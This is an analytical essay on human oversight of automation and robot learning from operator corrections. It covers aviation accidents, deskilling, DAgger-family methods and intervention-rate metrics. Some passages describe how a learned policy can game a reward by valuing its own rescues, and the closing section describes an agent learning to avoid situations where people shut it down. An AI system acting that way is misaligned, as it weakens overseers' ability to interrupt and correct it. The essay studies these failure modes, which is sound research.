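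The first officer wanted to continue down to the runway, so he pushed the control wheel forward. This moved the elevators, the hinged flaps at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot was commanding a climb, and it responded by tilting the whole tailplane in the nose-up direction, from 5.3° to 12.3°, close to its limit. The tailplane is more powerful than the elevators, but for a while the two largely cancelled out, and the aircraft kept descending as the inputs opposed each other more strongly.

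The crew eventually disconnected the autopilot, but the tailplane stayed where the autopilot had left it. The captain took the controls, could not keep the nose down and decided to go around after all. The extra engine thrust pushed the nose up further, and the aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and fell.

Human factors researchers call the first officer's push a mode error, an action that suits a different state of the system from the one it is in. With the autopilot off, pushing the wheel would have been the normal way to descend. In go-around mode, pushing the wheel did not disconnect the autopilot, though a pilot might well expect it to. In 1993, after similar incidents, Airbus had recommended a modification that would let a firm push on the wheel disconnect the autopilot in this mode, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on the aircraft.

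#### Lion Air flight 610

The first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened on 29 October 2018, when Lion Air flight 610 went into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots had not been told about MCAS (the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System), software that tilts the tailplane to push the nose down when the aircraft seems to be climbing too steeply for its speed. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which on this aircraft read about 21° too high.

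According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, each time MCAS lowered the nose, the captain pressed the trim switch on his control wheel to raise it again. The switch interrupted MCAS, but the software could start again five seconds after he released it because the sensor still gave the same false reading. He countered it more than 20 times. He then handed the controls to the first officer, whose presses on the switch were too short to undo what MCAS had done, and the aircraft dived.

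The captain correctly saw that the nose was too low and responded sensibly. Boeing's design treated each of his corrections as a temporary interruption, so MCAS would not stop no matter how many he made. More than 20 corrections in the same direction within a few minutes are strong evidence that something is wrong with the automation. Pulling back on the control column stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS.

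The previous evening, a different crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft. They used two switches to cut the power to the trim motor and flew on to Jakarta by hand. But they did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, or the stall warning that had shaken the captain's control column for most of the flight, so the engineers who checked the aircraft overnight lacked the most important clues. The crew's intervention worked on their own flight, but the next crew did not learn of it and had to work out the problem for themselves.

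Both crews understood what the aircraft should do, but the Nagoya crew also had to know that the autopilot was still flying and how to disconnect it. The Lion Air crew had to know that cutting the power was the only lasting remedy. Training could have taught them some of this, but the designers could also have made the obvious action work. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time they detect a steep climb.

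#### Sharing the controls on purpose

In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, Abbink argues that designers should avoid handovers in cars altogether. He prefers haptic shared control, in which the automation applies force to the steering wheel while the driver holds it. The driver feels at once when the automation starts to turn the car, and can push back. At Nagoya, by contrast, the pilot was moving one control surface while the autopilot moved another.

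His co-author Petermeijer disagrees and thinks traded control is the better way to make roads safer. Earlier work by de Winter found that shared control had only small benefits over manual driving, although its defenders reply that it is meant to keep drivers involved so that they catch the automation's errors. De Winter and colleagues agree that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. Few experiments have compared the two directly, so their conclusion is closer to an informed opinion than a finding.

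### Loss of skill

Whether an operator's correction works also depends on skills that she may no longer practise. If the chance that a correction works falls from 80% to 40% and nothing else changes, the break-even error rate in the first example doubles to about 1.5%. An operator who was useful with a system that errs 1% of the time would then do more harm than good.

Experiments support Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use. De Winter and colleagues describe one from 1958 in which 300 people learned to keep a model aircraft level and on target, then stopped practising for between a day and two years. Those who stopped for one or two years had clearly got worse, but they recovered within about 15 minutes. A pilot who takes over for the last hour of a flight probably has time to recover, but a driver with three seconds does not. In other research, people forgot step-by-step procedures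 more readily than continuous skills such as steering. This is a problem because operators often need a rarely used procedure when automation fails.

There is much less evidence that automation in particular causes the loss. In one simulator study, short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings each year, but the two groups flew aircraft of different weights. Such a comparison also can't show whether pilots have lost a skill or never fully acquired it. A proper test would need one group to stop practising by hand for a long time while another continued, and few airlines or pilots would agree to that. In 2017, without such a test, the US Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions permit.

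In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

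The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the drop. Critics pointed to the workload. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. The patients may also have differed. Even with the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the rate before they had it. If lost skill were the only change, one would expect the software to make up for more of the drop.

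Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something, and searched less actively when it was off. That habit would be closer to complacency than to forgetting, and perhaps quicker to reverse. The study doesn't show which happened, but a hospital would need to know, because a doctor who has lost a skill needs practice, while one who is searching less actively may only need to know that the software is off. Researchers could learn more by following doctors for longer, keeping the workload steady and recording where they look.

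Bainbridge's concern about later operators, who have never done the job without automation, applies to these tools too. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had learned to judge reports before the tool existed, and they knew how to read the raw records when a score looked wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who joined later would do as well, but they could not find out because their data end in December 2017, sixteen months after the tool was introduced.

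## How a deployed policy learns from operators' corrections

An operator's corrections can also improve the system if engineers train the policy on them. Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to train a policy on human behaviour, uses no corrections. An expert performs the task many times, and engineers train the policy to choose the action the expert chose in each recorded situation. But experts make few mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one.

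Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed the effect with a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space. They trained a policy to steer by copying a human player. Training on more of the player's laps did not make the kart fall off less often, because the laps were nearly all alike. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck up against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in.

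A small error therefore puts the policy in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another error.

### How errors add up

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $\epsilon$ be how often the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert visits. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's, then

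$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost can reach 100, the most that any policy can incur in 100 steps. A policy that matches the expert's action in 99% of the situations the expert visits can therefore fail completely. This happens if it always makes the wrong move at the first step and can never undo it, even though it matches the expert in all 99 later situations the expert visits. If the errors are spread evenly and the policy never recovers, the expected number of bad steps is about 37. If it recovers at once from every error, the expected number is one.

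The bound improves when engineers measure errors in the situations that the policy itself visits:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes every action after it. If $u = 1$, the extra cost in the example is at most 1 instead of 100. If the expert needs a while to correct a mistake, $u$ might be 20, and so might the extra cost. If one mistake ruins the task, as when a robot drops a glass, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first. The comparison between 100 and 1 also overstates the advantage of the second approach, because a 1% error rate is harder to reach in the policy's own situations than in the expert's.

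Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to reduce errors in those situations. The expert first performs the task, and engineers train a policy on the recording. Then the policy performs the task, and the expert labels each situation the policy encountered with the action the expert would have taken. The engineers add these labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat. In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did.

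Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies meets the second bound, apart from an added constant. Here $\epsilon$ is the error of the best single policy on the situations from all the rounds. The proof assumes that the expert can label every situation and that the training loss is strongly convex, which the losses of large neural networks generally are not. For today's robots, the bound therefore supports collecting data in this way but doesn't guarantee the result.

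### Letting the operator take over

People find it difficult to label actions for DAgger. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu et al., 2020) points out that a 30-second task with 20 robot actions per second needs 600 labels for every attempt. The person must also estimate each action without feeling how the robot responds to it. Some versions of DAgger switch control at random between the person and the policy, which makes the controls feel delayed. DAgger also lets a half-trained policy act, which can be dangerous on a road, though not in a game.

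*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the operator decide when to take control ("HG" stands for human-gated). The policy drives until the operator judges the situation unsafe. The operator then takes full control, steers back to safety and returns control to the policy. HG-DAgger adds only these recoveries to the training data. DAgger's bound no longer applies directly, because the operator labels only the situations that look dangerous.

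Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with parked cars to steer around. They trained policies in simulation and on a real car with simulated obstacles. A safety driver sat in the real car while a second person, who could see the simulated road, made the corrections with a separate steering wheel. All the methods started from 10,000 recorded actions and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In the real-car tests, the behavioural cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The researchers warn that the car data are too limited for firm conclusions. In simulation, HG-DAgger also learned faster, while DAgger became unstable in later rounds. The researchers suspect this was because the controls felt delayed, which made the expert's labels worse.

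The researchers also used the takeovers to work out when the policy was unreliable. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers measured its "doubt" by how much the networks disagreed. They set a threshold at the average doubt for the most recent quarter of takeovers. The simulated car had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when they started it in situations below the threshold, compared with 7.5 in situations above it. Engineers can therefore use operators' corrections to improve a policy and the timing of takeovers to learn where it needs supervision.

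An operator who decides when to intervene has to watch the system constantly, and people do this badly when it usually works. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has the robot request help instead. The robot asks when a situation is novel, meaning that several versions of the policy disagree about what to do, or risky, meaning that a second model estimates the policy is unlikely to finish the task. The risk test matters because a familiar step can still be difficult.

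The operator sets a budget, such as requests for help in 1% of steps. The software chooses thresholds that only the most novel or risky 1% of past situations would have exceeded. It returns control to the robot once the robot's proposed action is close to what the operator is doing and the estimated risk is below its median. This condition is stricter than the one for requesting help, so that control does not keep switching back and forth.

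In simulation, a robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Without help, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for behavioural cloning. The comparison is not quite fair, because the operator performed about 44 actions per successful training attempt with ThriftyDAgger and 20 with HG-DAgger. When a surgical robot had to route a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, which is too close to tell which method is better.

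ThriftyDAgger's advantage was clearer when Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots each. With HG-DAgger, the participants watched all three robots and chose when to step in, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks on average. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a card-matching game until a robot requested help, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average.

But someone who is playing cards can't catch a failure that the robot does not report. When a person was available to help with the ring task, LazyDAgger, an earlier method that also relied on the robot's requests, succeeded in only 11 of 20 attempts, while ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger succeeded in all 20. Twenty successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, so this test can't show that ThriftyDAgger requests help whenever it should.

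### Which recordings to train on

HG-DAgger discards the steps the robot took by itself. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that a policy trained without those steps may behave quite differently from the previous one and make new mistakes in places where nobody has recorded a correction. Their method, intervention weighted regression (IWR), keeps the robot's steps but samples them and the corrections in equal numbers. If the log contains 9,000 robot steps and 1,000 correction steps, each correction step counts nine times as much as each robot step. Operators tend to step in where a task needs a precise sequence of movements, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine, so the extra weight is meant to emphasize those parts of the task.

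They tested IWR on two simulated tasks. All the policies in the last three rows had the same amount of additional human data:

| Training data | Threading a rod, one operator | Using a coffee machine, three operators |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Corrections, without the robot's own steps (HG-DAgger) | 75.3% | 69.6% |
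| Corrections and the robot's own steps, weighted equally (IWR) | 87.3% | 87.5% |

The success rates somewhat overstate typical performance, since each comes from the best version of the policy saved during training. The difference between the last two rows comes mainly from how the methods use the data. When the researchers applied IWR to the recordings made with HG-DAgger, it reached 87.3% and 85.6%. The weighting was also important, since the same approach without it reached only 74.7% on the threading task.

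Repeated updates made only a small difference. When one operator collected all the corrections in a single round instead of three, the success rate was about the same on the threading task and about 7% lower on the coffee task, which has more difficult steps.

### How Sirius weights an operator's record

Sirius, the method that treats a takeover as a sign of the operator's trust, uses the timing of interventions as well as their content. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, designed it for robots that keep working while they learn. It has four steps:

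1. An operator gives 30 to 80 demonstrations, and engineers train a first policy on them.
2. The robot works while an operator watches, takes over with a hand controller when it does badly, and hands control back.
3. Software sorts the recorded steps into four classes: demonstrations, interventions, the robot's steps just before an intervention, and its other steps.
4. A new policy trains on the weighted data while the robot continues to work with the current one. The new policy then replaces it, and the process repeats from the second step.

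The weight of each class is the share it should have in training divided by its share of the recordings. Interventions always get half of the training, the steps before them get none, and demonstrations keep their natural share. The robot's other steps get whatever remains. In an invented log of 10,000 steps, the weights would be:

| Class | Recorded steps | Share of the log | Share of the training | Weight |
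|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Interventions | 800 | 8% | 50% | 6.25 |
| Robot's steps just before an intervention | 400 | 4% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot's other steps | 7,800 | 78% | 40% | 0.51 |

The steps just before an intervention get no weight because the operator needs time to react. The robot is already doing something wrong during those steps, and a policy that copied them would learn the mistake. Liu and colleagues found that their operator took about two seconds to react, or roughly 15 robot actions, so they exclude the last 15 actions before every takeover. This rule is crude because it leaves part of the mistake in the training data if the mistake began earlier, and discards good actions if the operator reacted faster. In tests on the two simulated tasks, the policy did worse when the researchers removed the special treatment of any class, and when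 interventions made up either more or less than half of the training.

The researchers ran three rounds on two simulated tasks and two tasks with a real robot, which inserted gears and packed coffee pods. The policies improved over the rounds, and after the third they did better than those of every other method tested, including IWR. The reported advantage over the best earlier methods was 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot. Operators also controlled a smaller share of the steps with each round. By the third round of the gear task, the robot worked alone most of the time.

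The evidence from the real robot is limited. Each task had one operator, and the researchers evaluated one training run per method with 32 attempts. Another operator might react more slowly or tolerate more risk, which would change both the corrections and the right number of steps to exclude.

Sirius can also work with much less data. In a simulated task where the robot fits a nut onto a column, the researchers kept only the 500 attempts with the most interventions, out of more than 3,000 recorded. The policy trained on these did at least as well as one trained on all the attempts, and learned in half the time. Most of the attempts in which the operator did not intervene therefore seem to have added little.

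Some of the same researchers later built OLAF, a system that learns from the moments before a takeover. The user stops the robot and types what it should have done, such as moving to the left. A language model selects the best match from a list of simple movements, and the software substitutes that movement for the robot's recorded actions just before the stop. These substitutions teach the policy to avoid a mistake, rather than to recover from one as a takeover does. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that verbal corrections alone raised the success rate by 17.8% on average. The benefit depends on the language model selecting the right movement, because that one movement replaces all the actions in the interval.

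### Takeovers as penalties

The methods so far all train the policy to imitate someone, so a policy trained on clumsy corrections will learn to be clumsy. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward. Training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely, so the policy can become better than its operator.

RLIF gives the policy a negative reward when an intervention begins. Suppose this penalty is −1 and the learning algorithm counts each later step 5% less than the one before. The penalty is then about −0.60 for an action 10 steps before the takeover and −0.21 for one 30 steps before. The blame therefore fades gradually with distance from the takeover, whereas Sirius cuts it off at 15 actions. If the policy often passes through the same situation without a takeover, the situation's estimated value rises again.

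In RLIF, the policy learns to avoid operator takeovers. This makes it safer only if operators take over at roughly the right times, when there is danger.

HIL-SERL combines corrections with a reward for completing the task. *UniIntervene++*, which builds on it, explains that HIL-SERL stores every correction with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and trains on both sets. The corrections help because rewards are rare at first. A robot that moves at random may never get a USB plug into its socket, so it has nothing to learn from until someone guides it there. Because the robot's failures also stay in the data, the policy can learn which actions to avoid.

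### Automatic intervention in 2026

HIL-SERL needs a skilled person to watch the robot throughout training. Recent work tries to shift some of this work to software. AutoIntervene automates the switch between the policy and its helper. AutoSERL uses a single demonstration to guide the robot and to rescue it from failures that engineers defined in advance. UniIntervene uses a pretrained recovery policy to step in when the robot's estimated chance of success keeps falling.

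*UniIntervene++* (October 2026) goes further by learning when to intervene while the robot's policy is still improving. Its intervention agent, a second trained model, repeatedly chooses whether to leave control with the policy, steer the arm back towards a recorded successful attempt, or run a program made of standard movements. The agent learns the value of each option from the results, with a small penalty for using help and for taking a long time. Its corrections go into both stores, as a person's would in HIL-SERL.

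An agent like this could keep helping a policy that no longer needs it. To prevent this, the system regularly makes the policy work unassisted for short periods and checks its progress against a demonstration. These periods get longer after the policy passes several checks and shorter if the robot strays too far or has to stop for safety. They also provide evidence of what the policy would have done if nobody had stepped in, which ordinary supervision does not.

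The researchers compared the methods on one robot arm with five tasks, which included inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel:

| Method | Average success | Human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The drop in human intervention is much more impressive than the gain in success. UniIntervene even did slightly better at wiping the whiteboard, with 90% against 86.7%. Some of the human work has presumably moved to supplying the demonstrations and the building blocks of the program. A person also remains on hand to take over in an emergency but now has very little to do, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about.

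### Task success and safety

Most of these experiments measure how often the robot completes its task. This is a poor measure of safety, because a robot that knocks over a cup on its way to inserting a plug still counts as successful. In a hypothetical example, a robot makes 100 attempts, stalls in 20 and breaks a part in one. After an update, it stalls in five of another 100 attempts and breaks a part in three. Its success rate has risen from 79% to 92%, but it breaks three times as many parts.

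If operators step in mainly when the robot stalls, as they tended to in *Q-OIL*, a policy trained on their corrections may learn to keep going when it should stop.

A low intervention rate doesn't establish safety either. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) treat safety and autonomy as separate measures and note that withholding help a robot needs can make it less safe. Intervention counts can also leave out the most worrying cases. Hoque and colleagues counted interventions only in successful attempts, because failed attempts run until the time limit and would distort the averages. That is reasonable for comparing workloads, but it excludes the attempts in which help came too late or didn't work.

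HG-DAgger has the most direct evidence on safety, since Kelly and colleagues counted collisions and departures from the road when the finished policy drove alone. Safety during training depends on the operator, and the researchers warn against using HG-DAgger where a person can't quickly recognise danger and react to it. Sirius also relies on its operator for safety while the robot works. The robot completed every task with the operator's help, but that result doesn't show how often she had to prevent an accident or whether the robot damaged anything before she took over.

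Researchers could separate the two kinds of gain by also reporting collisions, excessive force and damage, both with and without the operator present. They would need many more attempts than the 15 to 100 typical of these studies. For example, if an update cut the rate of damaging failures from 2% to 1%, a test of 100 attempts would show, on average, two such failures before the update and one after, and chance could easily produce or reverse that difference.

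## How operators' errors and silences enter the learned policy

Methods that learn from corrections also learn from operators' mistakes. An operator may correct the robot badly, step in too late or miss the failure. Even a well-timed intervention can do harm if the policy learns to avoid intervention rather than the error that prompted it.

### Poor corrections

Developers usually test these methods on simulated operators, because experiments with real people are slow and expensive. They must therefore assume when a person would step in and how good the correction would be. *Q-OIL* checked such assumptions against the behaviour of eight people who already knew how to control a robot remotely. Each person supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

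To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how far the robot was from finishing. They scored an action $a$ in situation $s$ as

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of steps to the goal after action $a$, and $a^*$ is the reference policy's action. A score of 1 is optimal, and a score of 2 means the task will take twice as long. People's corrections averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for their demonstrations of the whole task. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took control.

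Some of the difference may arise because a demonstration starts from a convenient position, whereas a takeover often starts where the robot has got stuck. The reference policy's estimates may also be unreliable in positions it rarely visited. But the participants were experienced, and their corrections were worse than their demonstrations in every case, so engineers have little reason to treat corrections as expert examples.

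Simulated operators usually step in when the robot's current action is bad. When real people took over, the robot's current action was hardly worse than at other times, but the robot had made little progress over the preceding steps. A model that predicted interventions from stalled progress identified 61% of the steps at which people intervened, compared with 45% for a model based on the quality of the current action. However, only 17.5% of the progress model's predictions were correct, so much of people's timing remains unexplained. Participants were asked to step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may have contributed to this pattern.

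The researchers found that copying corrections can also cause problems when the person and the robot solve the task differently. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left while the robot is learning to grasp it from the right. Both grasps work, but training the policy to imitate one while it practises the other gives it conflicting training signals.

Their remedy, also called Q-OIL, uses corrections as hints about what to try. It trains the policy by reinforcement learning and adds a small bonus to every action the operator took. A simple bonus for a rescue would also raise the value of the mistake that led to it, because reinforcement learning values an action partly by what follows it.

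Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The reward for completing the task is $r$, the next situation and action are $s'$ and $a'$, and the factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The bonus $b$ is zero whenever the robot acted by itself. The policy learns to choose actions with a high $Q_{\text{opt}}$, but both estimates use $Q_{\text{task}}$, which contains no bonuses, for the value of the future.

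In an invented example, completing the task earns 1, each corrected step earns a bonus of 0.1, and each later step counts 5% less than the one before. With a single estimate, a 20-step rescue would add about 1.2 to the value of the mistake just before it, so the robot would gain more from needing rescue than from finishing the task. With two estimates, the rescue's bonuses add nothing to that value. In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single estimate got worse as the bonus grew.

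Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL did best. HIL-SERL and RLIF did not learn the tasks in the time available. On a real arm with one supervisor, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other methods, and it required almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained model that controlled a two-armed robot. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while with the best competing method it never did. The robot also poured coffee beans into a beaker in seven of ten attempts, compared with three of ten, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

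Q-OIL's advantage depends on the operator's skill. When the researchers simulated an operator whose corrections always succeeded, most methods learned well, including HG-DAgger, which simply imitates the corrections. Q-OIL may therefore add little when the operator is very good.

### Late corrections

An operator's correction can be skilful but come too late to show the policy how to avoid the original mistake. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the operator takes over just before the crash, the policy can learn from the recording how to avoid a tree. But it has no example of how to stay on the path, so it will probably drift again and need another rescue.

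*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) contains the theoretical result behind this example: a policy can copy an expert's recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the situations that require them.

Zhu and her colleagues measured the effect of delay most clearly using a computer program as the expert. They used HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid on either early corrections or an equal amount of late ones. Its runs ended prematurely about three times as often with the late corrections. The researchers used a program because the humanoid is too difficult for a person to control, but this also let them set the delay precisely.

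Operators may react late because they are distracted or because a small error becomes visible only after it has grown. Zhu and colleagues also expect delays to lengthen as the policy improves, because experts come to trust it to recover from minor mistakes. But they asked experts to tolerate more error in later rounds of their experiments, so the results don't show that trust causes the delay. Some delays arose without prompting when people supervised simulated cars, because experts sometimes failed to react in time and sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover.

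Sirius's fixed cut-off of 15 actions before a takeover is too short when a distracted operator lets an error develop for much longer, but a longer cut-off would remove more good actions. Zhu and colleagues instead try to identify which of the actions before a takeover were bad, using a method they call Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI):

1. The expert rates how late each takeover was, from 1 (the car had made a minor mistake) to 4 (it had crashed or nobody could have saved it).
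2. Software compares stretches of driving that ended in a takeover with stretches that did not. It assumes that the first kind contains more error, provided the expert was at least as tolerant at the time.
3. A cost model learns to assign a cost to each action so that the total costs agree with these comparisons.
4. The policy learns to copy the expert's actions and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else.

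If the actions in two stretches have total costs $C_1$ and $C_2$, the model's probability that the first is worse is

$$P(1 \text{ is worse}) = \frac{e^{C_1}}{e^{C_1} + e^{C_2}}$$

With totals of 3 and 1, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the costs until the stretches that ended in takeovers usually have the higher totals. An action that also appears in many uneventful stretches should therefore get a low cost, even if it sometimes happens just before a takeover. The researchers also trained the model to give higher costs to actions that differed more from the expert's. Without this addition, 99% of the highway runs failed.

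People supervised the cars in three simulated road environments. The table shows the share of runs that ended because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. EIL is Spencer and colleagues' method, which treats the robot's actions as good unless a takeover soon follows.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| EIL | 100% | 30% | 44% |
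| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |

The improvement on the highway is large, but the improvement at the intersection is only about the size of the variation between results. LfDI also had extra highway data from runs that nobody supervised. Without those runs its failure rate was 50%, which is a fairer figure to compare with HG-DAgger's 85%. A car that fails in a third of its runs is still far from usable, although the researchers had made the task harder by adding traffic and raising the speed limit.

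LfDI also depends on honest and accurate ratings. When the researchers replaced the experts' ratings with the delay the researchers had asked for, the failure rate on the highway rose from 34% to 58%. Unlike a volunteer in an experiment, an employee has a reason to hide a late reaction. If she chooses "4" after a crash, she is reporting her inattention to her employer, so she may prefer to choose "2".

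### Silence recorded as approval

EIL failed in every highway run because it treats an expert's silence as approval. When experts react late, much of the driving it records as good is already going wrong.

Spencer and colleagues had a sensible reason for learning from silence, since an expert who leaves the robot alone also gives some information about it. They assume the expert has a region of "good enough" behaviour in mind, does nothing while the robot is inside it, and takes over to bring the robot back as soon as it leaves.

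EIL accordingly labels the robot's recorded actions as good, except for those just before a takeover, which it labels as bad. It then learns a cost for each action, which must be below a threshold for good actions and above it for bad ones. When the expert has control, the expert's action must have a lower cost than the alternatives. The policy chooses the action with the lowest cost.

The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to turn a sharp corner. EIL learned to take the corner without collisions after 311 steps of expert control. HG-DAgger needed only 223, but the car then weaved, because the training data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. On a measure of how sharply the steering changed, the EIL car scored 0.0135, the HG-DAgger car 0.0217 and a human driver 0.0114. EIL therefore learned something useful about ordinary driving from the periods when the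 expert did not intervene.

But this expert was unusually reliable. The researchers had trained the expert to intervene consistently, and each run lasted only 50 to 70 steps. In simulation, the policy learned very little from an expert who rarely intervened. With an inconsistent simulated expert in a racing game, some bad situations received good labels, and performance stopped improving at a lower level. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) also warns that methods of this kind perform well only when the expert intervenes consistently.

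An operator who supervises a reliable system for months is unlikely to meet that condition. In the experiments on complacency, people noticed 82% of an automated routine's failures when its reliability varied and 33% when it was constant. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 runs and fails in 100 of them, and the operator intervenes in every failure she notices. If she notices 82% of the failures, she misses 18, and EIL's rule records those as good. If she notices 33%, the rule records 67 failures as good.

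Mislabelling 67 runs among nearly 10,000 is more dangerous if the failures are concentrated in one kind of situation. Suppose a self-driving car meets a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk in 150 of the runs, and all 100 failures occur there, while the car handles the other 50 correctly. The attentive operator doesn't intervene in 68 of these runs, of which 18 (26%) are failures. The inattentive operator doesn't intervene in 117, of which 67 (57%) are failures, so most of the supposedly good examples of this situation would show the car doing the wrong thing.

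Filtering runs by how they ended, as Gu and colleagues do with their robot, would remove those that ended in a collision, but probably not those in which the pedestrian jumped out of the way.

Another approach is to model the operator's decision to stay silent. *MILE* (2025) points out that earlier methods weight unsupervised and corrected steps by rules of thumb, without modelling why the person chose not to intervene. Its model estimates how interventions come about and how satisfied the person is with the robot. This is better than assuming silence always means approval, but the model still can't distinguish a satisfied operator from an inattentive one if their records are identical.

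### When a falling intervention rate looks like progress

Developers often use the rate of interventions to measure progress. In the example above, it falls from 82 per 10,000 runs to 33, or by 60%, although the robot is no better. Other combinations can produce similar figures:

| Policy and operator | Failures | Detection rate | Interventions | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, attentive operator | 100 | 82% | 82 | 18 |
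| Original policy, inattentive operator | 100 | 33% | 33 | 67 |
| Better policy, attentive operator | 40 | 82% | 33 | 7 |
| Worse policy, inattentive operator | 200 | 33% | 66 | 134 |

The second and third rows have the same intervention rate, but the operator misses almost ten times as many failures in the second. In the last row, the policy fails twice as often as the original and the operator misses more than seven times as many failures, yet the intervention rate has fallen by a fifth. (The table leaves out needless interventions, which would also fall if the operator simply paid less attention.)

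Because operators tend to watch a policy less as it improves, a fall in the intervention rate may come partly from real progress and partly from lost attention. Liu and colleagues measure the operator's workload in Sirius by the share of steps under human control, a measure they call simplistic. It also captures little of the operator's mental effort, because she has to watch the robot constantly even when she is not intervening.

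California's disengagement reports have the same weakness. For years, the state required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often the automated driving ended because the software failed or the safety driver took over for safety reasons. People often compared companies by miles driven per disengagement. If a company's drivers took over every 10,000 miles and their detection rate then fell from 82% to 33%, the company would report about 25,000 miles per disengagement even though its software had not changed.

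Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. A company whose safety drivers take over early, as the drivers Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed did, will report more disengagements than one that tells its drivers to wait. Routes also affect the figure, since drivers have fewer reasons to intervene in a quiet suburb than in a city centre. The disengagement figure would be informative only if someone also measured how many failures the drivers missed and how often they took over unnecessarily.

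### Learning to avoid the operator

A policy can also lower the intervention rate by learning to avoid situations in which people intervene. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. By a simple average, outdoor work then earns 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside.

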